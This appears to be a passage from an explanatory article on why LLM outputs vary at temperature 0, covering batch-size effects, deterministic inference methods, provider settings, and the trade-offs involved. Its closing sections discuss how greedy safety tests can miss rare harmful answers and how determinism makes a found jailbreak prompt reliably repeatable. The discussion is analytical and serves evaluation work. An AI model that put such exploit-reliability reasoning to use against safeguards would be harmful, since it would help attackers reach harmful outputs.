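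| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 points | 0 |

FP16 is another 16-bit format, slightly more precise than BF16. The test has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was at most 1.6 points. FP32 greatly reduced the variation there too but did not always eliminate it.

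The first two models write long chains of reasoning before answering, which gives rounding errors more chances to change a token. Under greedy decoding, an error changes the chosen token only when the top two are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the leading tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so everything after that token could differ.

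#### Other users' requests

Rounding explains why adding numbers in a different order gives a different result, but not why the order changes between runs. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the many parallel threads in a graphics processor, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, disputes this explanation. It points out that a processor repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time, and that the calculations for generating text rarely depend on which thread finishes first.

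Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation to batch size. A server processes many users' requests together, and the software splits the sums differently for large and small batches to keep the hardware busy. Given the same set of requests, the server would produce the same answers. But a user cannot see or control the other requests, so the answers appear random. Yuan and colleagues' results are compatible with this account, since batch size was one of the factors they varied.

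Thinking Machines Lab prompted Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

If the rarer continuation had been a failure, p(x) for this prompt would have been about 0.8% at temperature 0. So in practice, p(x) under greedy decoding can lie strictly between 0 and 1 when tokens are nearly tied. This need not change the average failure rate much. If rounding errors are equally likely to favour either token, they add failures on some prompts and remove them on others.

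#### Rounding when a system samples

Rounding can also change the output when the temperature is above 0, even with a fixed seed. In the breakfast example, "toast" covers the range from 0 to 0.644. If rounding moves the end of that range to 0.645, a random number of 0.6445 selects "toast" instead of "eggs". That would affect one draw in 1,000, but if every token of a 1,000-token text had the same chance of changing, 63% of texts would differ in at least one token.

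*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts in token probabilities on several kinds of processor. It found that they can significantly affect sampled text, but that models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive. This is because the softmax turns a small change d in a token's logit into a change of about d × p × (1 − p) in the token's probability p. If d is 0.01, a probability of 50% changes by about 0.25 percentage points, while a probability of 99% changes by about 0.01 percentage points.

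Outputs vary much less at temperature 0 than they do with sampling. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a distinct output. Small differences in text can still affect results, as they did in the repeated temperature-0 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues.

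### Making inference deterministic

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which required changing three kinds of calculation. One is attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Software normally divides a long text into however many equal parts suit the current load, such as four parts of 250 tokens for a 1,000-token text. The new version keeps the part size fixed. If that size is 256 tokens, the same text is always divided into three parts of 256 and a remainder of 232.

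With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the system was slower. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention.

LMSYS soon added a similar mode to SGLang, a program for running language models (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Later work has looked for faster methods. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto slower calculations, which cut tokens generated per second by 56%. It suggests that this slowdown may be why developers mostly reserve deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

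*CoRun* (2026) argues that the calculations don't have to be the same for every batch size if the server controls which sizes it uses. By padding batches, it kept the output deterministic while processing 15% to 324% more than the approach that works for any batch size. The smallest gain suggests that that approach is not always much slower.

Determinism has to cover the whole system, not just the arithmetic. *Vosti* (2026) explains that a server may split a long prompt into pieces, reuse stored results from earlier requests or calculate several possible tokens ahead. Each of these choices can change the numbers that go into a calculation. A change of hardware or software version can also change the output.

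### What providers let users control

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can choose the temperature, seed and software, but users of the leading commercial models often cannot. In its documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature, top-p and top-k settings and says that some values return an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* specifies that the temperature for that earlier model must be 1.0 or unset and that top-k is not available.

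OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a test of language models on a graduate economics exam, reports that Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists temperature and top-p among the settings that reasoning models do not support. Sending a temperature directly to OpenAI for such a model returned an error. The same request succeeded through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, but the setting had no effect. A researcher could easily misreport such a result as greedy decoding.

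OpenAI has also offered a seed setting, but Joshi and colleagues note that the company promised only "mostly consistent" results. In the company's forum discussion *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user describes the setting as deprecated for this type of request.

These limits make it impossible to compare greedy decoding with sampling on some of the most widely used models. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, uses temperature 0 where it can and puts an asterisk next to models that do not accept it. The scores for the two groups therefore come from different decoding methods.

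### Arguments for and against determinism

Thinking Machines Lab argues that developers should treat unexplained variation as a bug. Removing it helps engineers reproduce failures. If a failure has a probability of one in 1,000 and nobody can repeat the original draw, an engineer needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again. With the same input, a recorded seed and deterministic software, one attempt is enough. An auditor could likewise check whether a system produced a disputed answer.

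Determinism also helps with regression tests, which developers run after each change to check that nothing has broken. If a suite has 200 tests and each fails at random 1% of the time, at least one fails in 87% of runs even when nothing has changed. A deterministic system gives the same results every time until someone changes it.

However, a new failure after a change is weaker evidence of a regression than it seems. Suppose a developer rewords a prompt, and p(x) for each test is 0.1 both before and after. Even with the same seed, the new wording may lead to an unrelated answer. About 9% of the tests would then go from passing to failing, and another 9% from failing to passing, even though the system was no better or worse. Detecting a change in p(x) still takes many seeds.

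Thinking Machines Lab also reports that deterministic inference benefits reinforcement learning. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model usually calculate slightly different probabilities. In one experiment, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this difference. Making the two calculations identical to the last bit prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

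#### Does determinism hide rare failures?

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference makes models look safer than they are, because a greedy test misses harmful answers that are less probable. They compare one greedy answer with eight sampled answers to harmful requests, across seven models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the greedy answer was harmful on 6% of prompts, and at least one of the eight sampled answers was harmful on 32%.

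These figures are weak evidence. Joshi and colleagues describe them as results from "our simulations", so they illustrate the argument more than they measure real models. The comparison is also uneven, because sampling gets eight chances to fail and greedy decoding gets one. If every prompt had the same p(x), a rate of 32% over eight draws would mean a single draw failed 4.7% of the time, which is less than the greedy rate. If p(x) varied between prompts, the single-draw rate could be anywhere from 4.7% to 32%. Their results on reasoning have the same problem, because they compare one greedy answer with 16 sampled answers, only one of which has to be right.

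Angell and colleagues' tests of five real models are better evidence that a greedy test can miss failures that users of a sampling system will encounter. But this problem comes from testing one decoding method and deploying another. If the deployed system also used greedy decoding and was truly deterministic, the improbable answers would never appear for the tested prompts. Its remaining failures would come from inputs the test did not include.

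Deterministic inference also does not require greedy decoding. *CoRun*, for example, keeps sampling decisions the same regardless of which other requests the server is handling. An evaluator could use such a system to draw 1,000 answers, each with its own recorded seed, count the rare failures and replay each one. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical variation at the start of their paper, but their experiments treat deterministic inference as greedy decoding.

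They accept that exact repetition is essential for regression tests, audits and some kinds of reinforcement learning. For other purposes, they recommend "distributional reproducibility", meaning that repeated tests give about the same rates even if individual answers differ. This is enough to estimate a failure rate.

#### Does it make exploits repeatable?

Joshi and colleagues also claim that determinism makes an exploit reliable once someone has found it. They do not test this in their safety experiments, but it follows from the definition of determinism if the input and the rest of the system stay the same. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 20% of the time under sampling and 10,000 people each try it once, about 2,000 succeed. With greedy decoding on a fully deterministic system, either all or none of them succeed, and people are much more likely to share a prompt that has already worked.

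Randomness gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts with the same prompt would succeed at least once 89% of the time. Randomness helps more when the attacker has only one chance, or when repeated attempts would alert the people running the system.

Developers can keep that protection and still reproduce failures by having a deterministic server give each request its own secret seed and record it. The shared prompt still works only 20% of the time for users, but an engineer with the seed and the full input can replay any of the 2,000 harmful answers.
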